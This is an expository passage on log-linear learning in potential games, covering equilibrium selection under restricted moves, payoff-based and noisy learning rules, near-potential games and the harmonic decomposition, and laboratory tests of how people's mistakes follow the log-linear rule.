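With the restriction, the column player needs two moves to get from R to L. Moving to M gives up 9. At M, R is available again with its payoff of 9, so continuing to L gives up another 9, for a total of 18. Going the other way still gives up 10, because after the row player's mistake L and M are equally good for the column player, who can move to M without giving up anything and then gains by moving to R. The stochastically stable profile is now (U,R).

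At β = 1 the players spend 73% of their time at (D,L) if the column player can move freely, but less than 0.1% under the restriction.

The cancellation in the tree argument fails because the best available payoff depends on the player's current action. In row U, the column player gets 0 from both L and M. The best payoff available from L is 0, but the best available from M is 9. The move from L to M therefore has resistance 0 and the move back has resistance 9, although the potential is the same at both ends.

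### Comparing two actions at a time

Binary log-linear learning repairs this. A round has three steps:

1. The draw picks one player at random, and the others repeat their actions.
2. That player picks a trial action at random from those it can reach from its current one.
3. It chooses between the current action and the trial by the softmax formula, applied to these two payoffs alone.

In Shamma's example, a column player at M who draws L as its trial action compares two payoffs of 0 and switches with probability one half. R no longer matters, so leaving (U,R) again has resistance 9 and (D,L) is selected. In general, the resistance of a switch from a to b is now the player's payoff loss, or zero if there is no loss. The resistance of this switch minus that of its reverse is again Φ(a) − Φ(b), regardless of the player's other actions.

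Hasanbeig and Pavel explicitly state the two conditions this argument needs. A player must be able to reach any of its actions from any other in one or more steps, and every step must be reversible. A robot moving on a grid satisfies both conditions, but a car on one-way streets violates the second.

Shamma notes that his analysis no longer yields the stationary distribution. For this version of the rule, however, detailed balance supplies one. If the trial is drawn uniformly from the reachable actions, including the current one, then

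μ(a) is proportional to exp(βΦ(a)) × c_1(a_1) × … × c_N(a_N),

where c_i(a_i) is the number of actions that player i can reach from a_i. The extra factors favour actions with many neighbours, but they don't depend on β, so the exponential term dominates when β is large. In the example, the share of time at (D,L) at β = 1 is 73% again.

Binary comparison is also useful when players can reach all their actions but have difficulty evaluating them. For this case, Maddux and colleagues give a time bound eight times as large as their bound for the standard rule, under the same assumptions. The factor of eight arises because the bound depends on the cube of the probability of the least likely choice, which can be half as large under the binary rule.

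The standard rule evaluates every action at each revision, while the binary rule evaluates only two, so the binary rule's guarantee requires fewer evaluations when players have more than 16 actions. Both guarantees are upper bounds, so they don't show which rule is faster in practice. In the stag hunt, which has two actions, the binary rule runs at half the speed of the standard rule because half of the trials repeat the current action. At β = 10, two hare hunters need 86 rounds on average to reach the stag, compared with 43 under the standard rule. The binary rule's guarantee also doesn't extend to restricted moves, since its proof requires every action to have some chance of being chosen at every revision.

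Hasanbeig and Pavel let players with restricted moves revise simultaneously, with revision probabilities that do not shrink as β grows. They prove that potential maximizers are selected if each player's payoff depends only on its own action, in which case the players have nothing to coordinate. Their more general theorem assumes, among other things, that the potential never falls along the way to the maximizer. This excludes the games in which equilibrium selection is a problem, those with a second strict equilibrium at a lower potential, because any single player's switch away from that equilibrium lowers Φ. In the stag hunt with θ = 0.3, for example, two hare hunters must pass through a potential of −0.3 to reach the maximizer.

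### Learning from one's own payoffs

Sometimes a player cannot evaluate even one alternative without trying it. A driver knows how long today's route took, but not how long another would have taken. Shamma presents a payoff-based version of log-linear learning for this situation. Each player remembers a baseline action and a baseline payoff, and everybody acts in every round:

1. With probability 1 − ε the player takes its baseline action. With probability ε it experiments, and takes a random action.
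2. It observes its own payoff u.
3. With probability exp(βu) / (exp(βu) + exp(βu_b)), where u_b is the baseline payoff, it makes the action it has just taken and the payoff u its new baseline. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

The player needs no information about the others, not even that they exist. However, experiments must be very rare. Marden and Shamma set their probability to ε = exp(−βm), with m large enough, as they do for independent revisions. More frequent experiments can cause two problems.

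Both players may experiment in the same round. Suppose that θ = 0.7, where the potential favours hares, and both hunters happen to try the stag together. Each earns 0.3 instead of 0, and at high β both almost certainly adopt it. If ε stays fixed while β grows, the hunters keep making such joint experiments but leave (1,1) ever more rarely, so they end up hunting the stag. Both are better off in this game, but play is no longer guaranteed to settle on potential maximizers.

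A baseline payoff can also be out of date. If a stag hunter's partner leaves, the hunter's payoff drops by 1, and under step 3 it records the lower payoff with probability only about exp(−β) per round. Until it does, it rejects the hare because it compares the hare's payoff with one it no longer gets. Experiments must therefore be rarer than these corrections. An m above 1 avoids both problems in the two-player stag hunt for every θ between 0 and 1.

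This makes the rule slow. With θ = 0.3, β = 10 and m = 1, each player experiments about once in 22,000 rounds. Two hare hunters then need about 950,000 rounds on average before both hunt stag, compared with 43 rounds when they know their payoffs.

If all players receive the same payoff, simpler rules are enough to reach the best profile. In "safe experimentation", from *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (Marden, Young and colleagues, 2009), a player experiments with probability ε and changes its baseline action only if it has just received more than ever before. In every round there is some chance that all players experiment at once and hit on the best profile, so they eventually play it. After that, nobody can receive more, so the baseline actions never change again, and the N players play the best profile in each round with probability at least (1 − ε)^N.

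With ε = 1%, that is 98% for two players but only 37% for 100. The argument also guarantees only a (ε/A)^N chance of discovery per round when each player has A actions, which is about 1 in 10⁴⁶ for 20 players with two actions each. Marden and colleagues have a second rule for games in which payoffs differ, but it leads only to some pure Nash equilibrium and does not select among them.

### A rule that selects for total payoff

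Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, also let players observe only their own payoffs, but their rule selects the pure Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, whatever its potential. The game need not have a potential.

Each player has a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood. A content player repeats its benchmark action and experiments with probability ε. If an experiment pays more than the benchmark, the player adopts the new action with probability ε^G, where G decreases as the gain grows. If its payoff changes when it did not experiment, the player waits for a second round before reacting. If the payoff is above the benchmark in both rounds, the player adopts the higher payoff as its new benchmark, and if it is below in both, the player becomes discontent. A discontent player tries a random action in every round and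 settles on it with probability ε^F, where F decreases as the payoff rises.

G and F are linear, with G below 1/2 and F below 1/(2N) for N players. If ε = exp(−β), the logarithm of each acceptance probability is therefore linear in a payoff, as in log-linear learning. Content players respond to payoff gains, as in the standard rule, but discontent players respond to the level of their payoff, which is how total payoff affects which outcome is selected. One player's random search disturbs the others until everybody is discontent, and the group is then most likely to settle where the sum of payoffs is high.

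Their example is a coordination game where both players get 40 at (A,A) and 50 at (B,B), and in a mismatch the A player gets 30 and the B player 10. A player who deviates alone loses 30 at (A,A) and 20 at (B,B), so (A,A) is risk-dominant and log-linear learning selects it. Pradelski and Young's rule selects (B,B) because it is easier to settle there from universal discontent. Moving from either equilibrium to universal discontent has a resistance of 2, because somebody has to experiment twice in a row. With F = 0.1 − 0.001u, the resistance of then settling is 0.12 at (A,A) and 0.10 at (B,B).

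The minimum tree resistance is 4.50 for (B,B) and 4.52 for (A,A), a margin of only 0.02, so the long-run odds of (B,B) over (A,A) are of order ε^(−0.02). Ignoring constant factors, the odds are about 1.15 to 1 at ε = 0.001 and reach ten to one only at ε = 10⁻⁵⁰. The steepest F that the conditions allow widens the margin to 0.125, which raises the required ε to about 10⁻⁸. An equilibrium then lasts on the order of 1/ε² rounds, so the players could stay at (A,A) for about 10¹⁶ rounds.

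The theorem also requires that any group that leaves out at least one player can always change the payoff of someone outside it. The stag hunt fails this condition because a hare hunter earns 0 whatever its partner does, and so has no reason to become discontent. If hare hunters earned an extra 0.01 when their partner also hunted hares, the condition would hold, and at θ = 0.7 the rule would select the stag, unlike log-linear learning.

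If the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, the rule's stochastically stable profiles maximize f × W − g × S, where W is the total payoff, S is the largest gain any player could make by switching alone, and f and g are the slopes of F and G, both taken as positive. In another of Pradelski and Young's examples, the payoffs are (30,30) at (A,A), (0,40) at (A,B), (24,23) at (B,A) and (10,20) at (B,B). The total is highest at (A,A), where it is 60, but the column player could gain 10 by switching. At (B,A) the total is 47 and the largest gain is 6. Play concentrates on (A,A) when g is less than 3.25 times f, on (B,A) when g is between 3.25 and about 5.7 times f, and on (B,B) when g is larger.

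## Noisy observations and games without an exact potential

So far, revising players have had correct information, and nearly every game has had an exact potential. Real players observe each other's actions imperfectly, misjudge their payoffs, and play games that have no exact potential. Small errors of this kind have small effects at low β, but at high β they can change which equilibrium is favoured, because rare mistakes determine where play settles.

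### Messages that arrive wrong

Akyol and Vasconcelos study a game in which each player earns 1 for every neighbour who chooses the same action. The game is equivalent to the stag hunt at θ = ½ with all payoffs doubled. Players learn their neighbours' actions from messages, each of which flips with probability p < ½.

Suppose a revising player receives many messages from each neighbour, each flipped with probability p, and scores an action by the share of messages that match it. A neighbour at 1 then adds 1 − p to the score of action 1 and p to the score of action 0. The difference is 1 − 2p, compared with 1 over a perfect link. Every payoff gap shrinks by this factor, κ, so the long-run distribution is still a Gibbs distribution, with βκ in place of β. With 10% of messages flipped, players with β = 10 behave like players with β = 8 and perfect links. If messages are instead lost with probability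 ε, and lost messages add nothing to the score, κ is 1 − ε. If links differ in quality, each link's weight in the potential shrinks by its own factor. This requires every link to be equally reliable in both directions, because otherwise one player would influence its neighbour more than the neighbour influences it.

The formula fails if the player hears each neighbour only once and assumes the message is correct. For two players and p = 0.1, the shares of time they spend matched are as follows.

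| β | Perfect link | Many messages, averaged | One message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 59.9% | 59.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 83.2% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99.97% | 90.0% |

At low β, the last two columns nearly agree. The softmax curve is almost straight near a payoff gap of zero, so averaging the messages before or after applying it makes little difference. Akyol and Vasconcelos prove that the two results agree to first order in β. At high β, a player with one message follows it, and the message is wrong 10% of the time, so a higher β cannot raise the share above 90%.

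On larger networks, single messages also break detailed balance. With three neighbours, p = 0.1 and β = 2, one more neighbour at 1 adds 2.3 to the log-odds of choosing 1 if the other two neighbours are split, but only 1.7 if both are already at 1. Two linked players can therefore influence each other by different amounts if their other neighbours play differently. Play then tends to go around some loops of profiles more often in one direction than in the other, which detailed balance rules out.

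Akyol and Vasconcelos simulated 100 players on a ring, a grid, a random network and a star. At β = 0.5, using a single message from each neighbour did about as well as averaging several. At β = 2, averaging reached a higher potential on every network and varied less between runs. Averaging five to ten messages per neighbour gave most of the benefit.

A player who receives several messages can also take a majority vote and treat the result as the neighbour's action. With two players, β = 5 and five messages each, the players match 95.5% of the time under averaging and 98.5% under voting. Voting does better here because it removes most errors, while the factor κ remains under averaging no matter how many messages arrive.

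The comparison with a lower β is exact only if neither action has an advantage. In the stag hunt, averaging messages that are flipped with probability p multiplies the penalty for disagreeing links in Φ by 1 − 2p but leaves the advantage of the better action unchanged. With θ = 0.3, p = 0.1 and β = 10, the two hunters' odds of (1,1) against (0,0) remain 55 to 1, as with a perfect link, while mismatches rise from 0.18% to 0.48% of the time. Two hare hunters take 18 rounds on average to both be hunting stag, instead of 43, because trying the stag alone now seems to lower a hunter's payoff by 0.2 instead of 0.3.

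### Errors in the payoffs

Maddux and colleagues let every observed payoff be wrong by up to ξ, where payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If ξ is at most 1/(2β), the expected potential still falls short of its maximum by at most ε plus a term proportional to βξ. In the earlier example with ten players and four actions each, the constant in that term is about 10⁹⁰, ignoring logarithmic factors. Since the potential lies between 0 and 1, the guarantee is informative in that example only if ξ is below roughly 10⁻⁹².

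They apply the same argument to players who choose an action uniformly at random with probability ξ and follow the softmax formula otherwise. ξ must be small relative to the softmax error rate. Suppose, for example, that ξ is 1% in the two-player stag hunt with θ = 0.3.

| β | Share of time at (1,1), standard rule | Share of time at (1,1), with 1% random choices |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.4% | 90.2% |
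| 10 | 98.0% | 89.3% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 59.5% |
| 50 | over 99.99% | 49.8% |

At β = 50, nearly all mistakes are random choices, which are equally common at both equilibria, so neither equilibrium has an advantage. A designer who adds a fixed amount of random exploration should therefore not set β as high as possible.

Random errors are especially a problem for players who learn only from the payoffs they receive. In the payoff-based rule from the previous section, a player compares each new payoff with a remembered baseline. If payoffs fluctuate, a high payoff that came from luck can become the baseline, and the player may then reject better actions for a long time. Leslie and Marden (2011), in *Equilibrium selection in potential games with noisy rewards*, show that a version of payoff-based log-linear learning makes only potential maximizers stochastically stable, even when payoffs are noisy.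 They write that no earlier algorithm reached the maximizer under such noise.

*Distributed Learning in Noisy-Potential Games for Resource Allocation in D2D Networks* (Ali, Coucheney and Coupechoux, 2019) applies binary log-linear learning to devices that transmit directly to each other and can only estimate their throughput. The rule converges to a Nash equilibrium that is also an optimal allocation of the radio resources.

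### When players count payoffs on different scales

In a weighted potential game, a player's payoff change equals the change in Φ times a positive weight that can differ between players. In the following game, the weight is 1 for player 1 and 0.4 for player 2.

| Actions | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Weighted potential Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| (A,B) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
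| (B,A) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (B,B) | 2 | 1.1 | 2.75 |

For example, if player 2 moves from (A,B) to (A,A), Φ rises by 2.25 and player 2 gains 0.4 times that, which is 0.9.

Φ is highest at (A,A), but log-linear learning favours (B,B). Once either player has left an equilibrium, the other's best response is to follow, so the smaller of the two players' losses from leaving determines how hard the equilibrium is to leave. The smaller loss is player 2's in both cases, 0.9 at (A,A) and 1.1 at (B,B). The resistance to leaving, as used in the previous section, is therefore 0.2 higher at (B,B), and the odds in favour of (B,B) grow like exp(0.2β).

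| β | Long-run share of (A,A) | Long-run share of (B,B) | Share of (A,A) by the Gibbs formula with Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 39.8% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 27.1% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| 10 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 92.4% |

(A,A) is also the risk-dominant equilibrium, since the product of the players' losses from deviating is 2.7 there and 2.2 at (B,B). The two criteria agree with log-linear learning in exact potential games, but here both select (A,A), while log-linear learning favors (B,B).

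This happens because player 2 responds to Φ as if its β were only 0.4 times player 1's. Multiplying player 2's payoffs by 2.5, or raising its β by the same factor, makes the potential exact. Leaving (A,A) then lowers Φ by at least 2.25 and leaving (B,B) lowers it by at least 2, so play favours (A,A). Neither player's ranking of outcomes changes, so best-response play stays the same. An analyst who knows only how each player ranks the outcomes therefore can't tell which equilibrium log-linear learning selects.

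Alós-Ferrer and Netzer showed in 2010 that the selection of potential maximizers does not extend beyond exact potential games. In their 2017 paper, *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*, they call this selection a "knife-edge result" for that reason and because it depends on players revising one at a time.

### Local potentials

Log-linear learning can still select a profile in some games that have no exact potential. Okada and Tercieux (2012), in *Log-linear dynamics and local potential*, use a weaker notion from Stephen Morris and Takashi Ui, the local potential maximizer. Suppose each player's actions are ordered. A profile a* is a local potential maximizer if there is a function that is highest at a* and, whenever a player takes one step towards its action in a*, the change in its payoff is at least the change in the function.

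In a two-player game with equilibria (A,A) and (B,B), this leaves two conditions for (A,A). Player 1 must lose more by leaving (A,A) than player 2 loses by leaving (B,B), and player 2 must lose more by leaving (A,A) than player 1 loses by leaving (B,B). In an exact potential game, the difference between the two losses is the same in both conditions. In the weighted example, the differences are 3 − 1.1 = 1.9 and 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so neither equilibrium is a local potential maximizer. If player 2's payoffs are multiplied by 2.4, the differences become 0.36 and 0.16. The game still has no exact potential, but (A,A) is now a local potential maximizer.

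Okada and Tercieux prove that a local potential maximizer is stochastically stable under log-linear learning if either the payoffs or the local potential is supermodular. Payoffs are supermodular if a player's incentive to choose a higher action never falls when others choose higher actions, as in the stag hunt. They also give a game without this property in which the result fails.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If player 2's payoffs are multiplied by ten, (A,A) is no longer a local potential maximizer, because player 1 loses only 3 by leaving it, while player 2 loses 11 by leaving (B,B). Log-linear learning still favours (A,A), because the smaller of the two players' losses from leaving is 3 at (A,A) and 2 at (B,B).

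The function must also use the same weight for every player. Otherwise (A,A) in the original example would qualify and the theorem would be false. An earlier version of the paper accordingly states Okada and Tercieux's result for constant weights. For two-player games with two actions, Okada and Tercieux also examine a modified rule, relative log-linear dynamics, which does select local potential maximizers with positive weights.

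### Reaching some equilibrium

Alós-Ferrer and Netzer proved in 2017 that play settles on a Nash equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game. In these games, players can get from any profile to a strict Nash equilibrium by switching to best responses one at a time. Only strict equilibria are stochastically stable, provided that every player sometimes revises alone, even if groups also revise together.

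The proof is the tree argument given earlier for potential games whose equilibria are all strict. That argument requires only a zero-resistance path of best responses to a strict equilibrium.

The theorem also corrects their 2010 result on best-response potential games, in which no cycle of best responses contains a strict gain. They had stated that log-linear learning always converges to Nash equilibria in such games, but later acknowledged a missing condition. The result holds if every pure equilibrium is strict. Without this condition it can fail, for example in a game where both players receive 0 if both choose B and 1 otherwise. At (A,A), each player is indifferent between A and B. If both can revise in the same round, they can both move to B without either making a mistake, so (B,B) is stochastically stable although it is not an equilibrium.

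Weak acyclicity is not necessary, because the sizes of the losses can also make play settle. One of their examples has four tied equilibria, which play can leave with a loss of x, and one strict equilibrium, which it can leave with a loss of y, where x and y are both between 0 and 1. No zero-loss path leads from the tied equilibria to the strict one. Play still favours the strict equilibrium if y is larger than x, and the tied equilibria if x is larger.

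In generalized ordinal potential games, players who switch only when they strictly gain must eventually stop, but log-linear learning may not settle on equilibria. An example is the earlier game of two cars at a crossing, where car A goes first in a tie. It has two equilibria, both with A at high priority. When A is at high, B waits whatever it announces, so it picks low half the time. When B is at low, A goes first whatever it announces, so it also picks low half the time. Once both are at low, B gains by switching to high, A then gains by doing the same, and the cycle can begin again. Even in the limit of infinite β, play spends 20% of its time at the two profiles with A at low, neither of which is an equilibrium.

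### How close to a potential game is close enough?

A game may also have payoffs that almost fit a potential. *Dynamics in near-potential games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2013) measures how far a game is from a given potential game by δ, the largest difference between the two games in any player's gain from switching actions while the others keep theirs. Finding the closest potential game is a convex optimization problem.

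Let h be the number of action profiles. A change of δ in the gains changes any transition probability of log-linear learning by a factor of at most exp(2βδ). The long-run share of a profile depends on products of h − 1 transition probabilities, one for each arrow of a tree, so the factors multiply to at most exp(2βδ(h − 1)). From this they derive that each profile's long-run share differs from the Gibbs formula for the nearby potential game by at most

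(exp(x) − 1) / (exp(x) + 1), where x = 2βδ(h − 1).

This is at most βδ(h − 1). For a fixed β, the shares therefore approach the Gibbs distribution as the game approaches a potential game. For a fixed δ, the bound approaches 1 as β grows, where it no longer restricts the shares. Candogan and colleagues explain that nearly perfect best responses make the long-run distribution very sensitive to small differences between games.

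A second bound holds in that limit. Every stochastically stable profile has a potential of at least

Φmax − 4δ(h − 1)

in the nearby game, and no player can gain more than 4δh by switching away from it alone.

Their example has two colleagues who can each work, shirk at the office or shirk at home. If both work, each gets 90. If both shirk in the same place, the first gets 1 and the second loses 1, and if they shirk in different places, each gets 24. In a cycle through the four shirking profiles, the player who switches gains 25, −23, 25 and −23 in turn. These sum to 4, so there is no exact potential. Replacing the payoffs of 1 and −1 with 0 gives a potential game at distance δ = 1. With nine profiles, only those with a potential of at least 90 − 32 = 58 can be stochastically stable. The profile where both work has potential 90 and every other profile has at most 48, so log-linear learning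 selects it.

The bound also gives a safety margin for payoffs measured with error. If a potential game has a single maximizer and a gap Δ to the next-best profile, errors of up to Δ/(8h) in every payoff cannot change which profile is stochastically stable. In the two-player stag hunt with θ = 0.3, this margin is 0.0125. The true margin is 0.1, since errors of that size can make the losses from leaving (1,1) and (0,0) both equal to 0.5.

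The margin becomes extremely small with more players, because h grows exponentially. For 14 players who are all linked to one another, it is 0.00007, although each earns 9.1 when everybody hunts the stag. Yet errors of up to 1 in every payoff would not change the selection. With such errors, players would have to accept total losses of at most 20.4 to get from all-0 to all-1, but at least 28.8 to leave all-1 for good. The margin is so small because it allows for errors adding up along all h − 1 arrows of a tree, although only a few steps between the two equilibria involve a loss.

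### Splitting a game into two parts

The number δ measures only the worst mismatch between a game and a potential game. In earlier work, Candogan and co-authors split all of a game's incentives into two parts. They list the payoff gain from every possible switch by a single player, then find the function Φ* whose changes fit these gains with the smallest sum of squared errors. The changes in Φ* are the potential part of the game. The remainder is the harmonic part, in which the total flow into each profile equals the total flow out, so it can only run in cycles.

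For the two cars, Φ* is half the number of cars at high priority. The table lists the switches in the order they form a loop.

| Switch | Gain | Potential part | Harmonic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| B raises while A is at low | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| A raises while B is at high | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| B lowers while A is at high | 0 | −½ | ½ |
| A lowers while B is at low | 0 | −½ | ½ |

The potential part represents the cars' shared preference for a higher priority, and the harmonic part represents which car goes first. Lin and colleagues explain that a common objective can represent an interaction in which two neighbours gain together, but not one in which one gains what the other loses. At a crossing, exactly one of two conflicting cars goes first, so their interaction is entirely of the second kind.

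Energy, the sum of squared gains, measures the size of the harmonic part, which the potential misses. The main example is a crossing of two-lane roads with eight vehicles, four turning left and four going straight. Each vehicle's path crosses four others, which makes 16 conflicts. Each conflict adds one unit of energy to the harmonic part. The potential part has 64 units, one for each conflict and one for each of the 48 pairs of conflicts that share a vehicle. The harmonic part is therefore 16 of the 80 units, or one fifth, for any number of priority levels.

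If every vehicle has d conflicts, the missed share is 1/(d + 1), which is half for the two cars. To see why this share falls as d grows, suppose a vehicle raises its priority while the others' levels are random. The potential part of its gain is the average number of vehicles it overtakes, and the harmonic part is the deviation from that average. The square of the average grows like d², while the variance grows only like d.

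The best common-objective model of the vehicles' choices also has a relative squared error of one fifth, measured in log-odds, at every β. This error weights all switches equally, as play does when β is small. At high β, play visits some profiles much more often than others, so the error weighted by visits can be smaller.

### Circulating play at low β

When β is small, the part of the game that Φ* misses appears as the circulation described earlier. Lin and colleagues prove that in any finite game, if players are drawn uniformly, the long-run shares match the Gibbs formula with Φ* up to terms of order β² as β goes to zero. To leading order, the net flow of probability between two profiles is proportional to β times the harmonic part of the switch between them.

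The two cars show how far this goes.

| Priorities (A, B) | Share at β = 1 | Gibbs formula at β = 1 | Share as β → ∞ | Gibbs formula as β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | 15.3% | 14.3% | 10% | 0% |
| low, high | 21.2% | 23.5% | 10% | 0% |
| high, low | 26.3% | 23.5% | 30% | 0% |
| high, high | 37.2% | 38.7% | 50% | 100% |

The formula's error is at most three percentage points at β = 1 and 0.04 points at β = 0.1. The general bound of Candogan and colleagues, with δ = ½ and four profiles, allows errors of up to 90 points at β = 1 and 15 points at β = 0.1. At β = 1, play makes about one net loop every 36 rounds in the direction of the table of switches, while the leading-order formula gives one every 32 rounds.

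For the eight vehicles, Lin and colleagues find that their formula for the rate at which play becomes irreversible is accurate to about 10% when β times the number of conflicts per vehicle is at most about 1, which here means β up to ¼. They prove no theorem for large β.

The harmonic part does not affect players who move only when they strictly gain. At the crossing, a vehicle can gain only by raising its priority, so with N vehicles and K priority levels, such play stops after at most N(K − 1) moves in total. If a fixed order of the vehicles breaks ties, all pure equilibria lead to the same crossing order. Treating the crossing as a potential game therefore does not affect predictions of where strict improvements end, but it can make predictions of log-linear play at high β wrong.

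### Can a designer remove the missed part?

Charging vehicles for high priority doesn't remove the harmonic part, because a price that depends only on a vehicle's own level changes only the potential part. Any price between 0 and 1 also removes the game's pure equilibria. Car B then saves money by lowering its priority when it has to wait anyway, and car A saves money by lowering its own when B is at low, so every switch in the loop is a strict gain. Lin and colleagues prove that a small price has this effect at every crossing with at least one conflict.

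Payments between vehicles can give the game an exact potential because they can depend on both vehicles' priority levels. If A pays B ¼ whenever their levels match and B pays A ¼ whenever they differ, each vehicle gains exactly ½ by raising its priority, whatever the other does. Breaking ties by a fair coin toss also gives an exact potential when there are two priority levels. With three or more, it reduces the harmonic energy but does not eliminate it.

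Changing how much a vehicle loses for each place in the queue has a limited effect on the missed share. Suppose all N vehicles conflict with one another, a fixed order breaks ties, and there are at least three levels. Lin and colleagues prove that the missed share is then at least 1/N for every payoff that depends only on the place in the queue, and exactly 1/N only if each further place lowers the payoff by the same amount. This simple payoff is therefore the closest of them to a potential game.

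A designer can also replace the payoffs. Lakheshar and Rezagholi (2026), in *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning*, give all players the same new payoff, chosen so that a switch that raises a player's original payoff never lowers the new one. They point out that the nearest exact potential game can reverse a player's preference between two actions. In their simulations of random two-player games with ten actions each, 96.6% of the altered games converged within the time limit, compared with 8.6% of the originals. Measured by the original payoffs, the players' average payoff was 3.6% lower. The simulations used replicator dynamics, in which actions with above-average payoffs become more common, rather than log-linear learning.

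The method can discard much of the information in the original payoffs. In the two-car example, a loop of best responses connects all four profiles, so the method assigns them the same payoff and the cars would choose their priorities at random. In the weighted example with actions A and B, it gives both players 3 at (A,A), 2 at (B,B) and 0 otherwise, so log-linear learning would settle on (A,A) instead of (B,B).

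## Do people's mistakes follow the log-linear rule?

The equilibrium a noisy process favours depends on the mistakes players make. In laboratory coordination games, people choose a best response more than 90% of the time, and they tend to err less when an error would reduce their payoff more, as the log-linear rule predicts. But they repeat their errors from one round to the next and lean towards the outcome they prefer.

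### Mistakes that are all equally likely

The main alternative to the log-linear rule is the uniform-mistake model, which Kandori, Mailath and Rob used in 1993 and Young used in a modified form that year. In Blume's version, a revising player chooses a best response with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws an action from a fixed distribution that ignores payoffs. In the two-player stag hunt, one mistake is enough to leave either equilibrium, so the model selects neither.

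In larger groups, the uniform model does select an equilibrium, because the number of mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium can differ. Suppose 14 players are all linked to one another and θ is 0.3. If everybody hunts hares, four mistakes make the stag the best response for the others. If everybody hunts the stag, it takes ten mistakes to make hares the best response. When players pick the wrong action 1% of the time, the odds of everybody hunting the stag rather than hares are 99⁶ to one, or nearly a trillion to one. Log-linear learning favours the same equilibrium.

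Other kinds of mistakes can reverse the result. In 1996 James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed that if error rates can differ between states of play, any strict equilibrium is the long-run outcome under some pattern of rates. Lim and Neary (2016) cite this critique in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* as one reason to measure errors in the laboratory. In the stag hunt, for example, suppose a player errs with probability ε when the partner hunts the stag, but only ε² when the partner hunts hares. If ε is 1%, the two players spend 99% of their time hunting hares, even at θ = 0.3.

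Blume's reply, in the 2003 version of *How Noise Matters*, is that a symmetry property of the noise is enough to preserve the usual selection in two-action games. The reason is easy to see when everybody is linked to everybody else. Let g(x) be the log-odds of choosing 1 when it pays x more than 0. Suppose that g rises with x and that g(−x) = −g(x), so that a loss of a given size is equally unlikely whichever action is the worse one. With k others at 1, the payoff gap is

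x_k = k − θ(N − 1).

The log-odds of all-1 against all-0 are the sum of g(x_k) for k from 0 to N − 1. If we pair each x_k with x_(N−1−k), the two gaps add up to (1 − 2θ)(N − 1), which is positive when θ is below ½. So if one gap is negative, the other is larger in absolute value, and the two values of g have a positive sum. Every rule of this kind therefore favours all-1 when θ is below ½.

The log-linear rule is the case g(x) = βx. Uniform mistakes are the borderline case. There, g has the same magnitude for every payoff gap, so the two terms of a pair can cancel, as they do with two players. Bergin and Lipman's errors break the symmetry because the chance of an error depends on more than the payoff it loses.

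### Players who want different things

The uniform and log-linear models can make different predictions when players have different preferences. Lim and Neary use Neary's "Language Game", in which 20 players each choose a or b and earn the average of their payoffs against the other 19. In one treatment, the 15 players in group A get 0.58 for matching on a and 0.42 for matching on b, while the five in group B get 0.20 for a and 0.80 for b. Everyone gets 0 for a mismatch.

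Getting from all-b to all-a takes nine mistakes, eight to make a the best response for group A and one more to bring in group B. Returning takes eleven, so uniform mistakes favour all-a, the majority's choice. The log-linear rule also takes into account the payoff lost by each mistake. The game has an exact potential because each player who chooses a raises everyone else's gain from a by the same amount, 1/19. The potential is 0.3 higher at all-b, so the log-linear rule favours the choice of the five players with a strong preference over that of the fifteen with a weak one.

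(Lim and Neary list all-a as the log-linear selection in another treatment, where group A has 12 members and group B has 8. The potential is 0.72 higher at all-b there too, so log-linear learning selects all-b in all three of their treatments.)

They also consider directed errors, in which players stray only towards the action their own group prefers. Economists often call these errors intentional, since people may make them on purpose to push others towards a better outcome.

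Hwang, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, show how much this matters for bargaining. Members of two populations meet in pairs, and each names a way to split a surplus. They get that split if they name the same one, and nothing otherwise. Any split that everybody expects can become a convention, which lasts until enough members of one population deviate to change the other population's best response.

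With uniform errors, the chance of escaping a convention depends only on the share of people who must deviate. With log-linear errors, an escape becomes rarer at a rate equal to that share times what each deviator gives up. Suppose the first side can get at most 2, the second side can get at most 1, and each unit the first side gains reduces the second side's payoff by half a unit. For a large population and a fine grid of demands, the theory gives the following conventions.

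| | Players may name any split | Players stray only to demand more |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform errors | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 |
| Log-linear errors | 0.83 and 0.59 | 0.67 and 0.67 |

In the top row, the first entry gives each side the same fraction of its maximum (the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution), and the second maximizes the product of the payoffs (the Nash bargaining solution). The two coincide because the trade-off is a straight line. Log-linear errors favour more equal splits because a player who gets little from a convention loses little by breaking it, so conventions that give one side little are easy to leave.

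The models' predictions are more similar in a related game where players still get what they demand if their demands add up to less than the total. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) finds that uniform and log-linear errors both lead to the Nash solution in this game, except that intentional log-linear errors lead to a more equal split.

### Red and blue on a ring

In 2016 Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax published an analysis of errors in two laboratory experiments with 260 participants. *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) uses the same data to test what happens to the group as a whole. Participants played in groups of twenty on a ring-shaped computer network, each with four neighbours, and all chose red or blue simultaneously for 150 rounds. A player earned 1 for each neighbour who chose the same colour, and a bonus P for choosing their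 assigned colour, which was red for half of each group and blue for the other half. Participants saw only their neighbours' last choices, and did not know their neighbours' payoffs or the shape of the network.

In 96% of decisions, people chose a best response to what they had just seen. They made mistakes less often when a mistake reduced their payoff more. The log-linear rule fits with a β of 1.5, which implies that mistakes that lower the payoff by 1, 3 and 5 have error rates of 18%, 1.1% and 0.06%.

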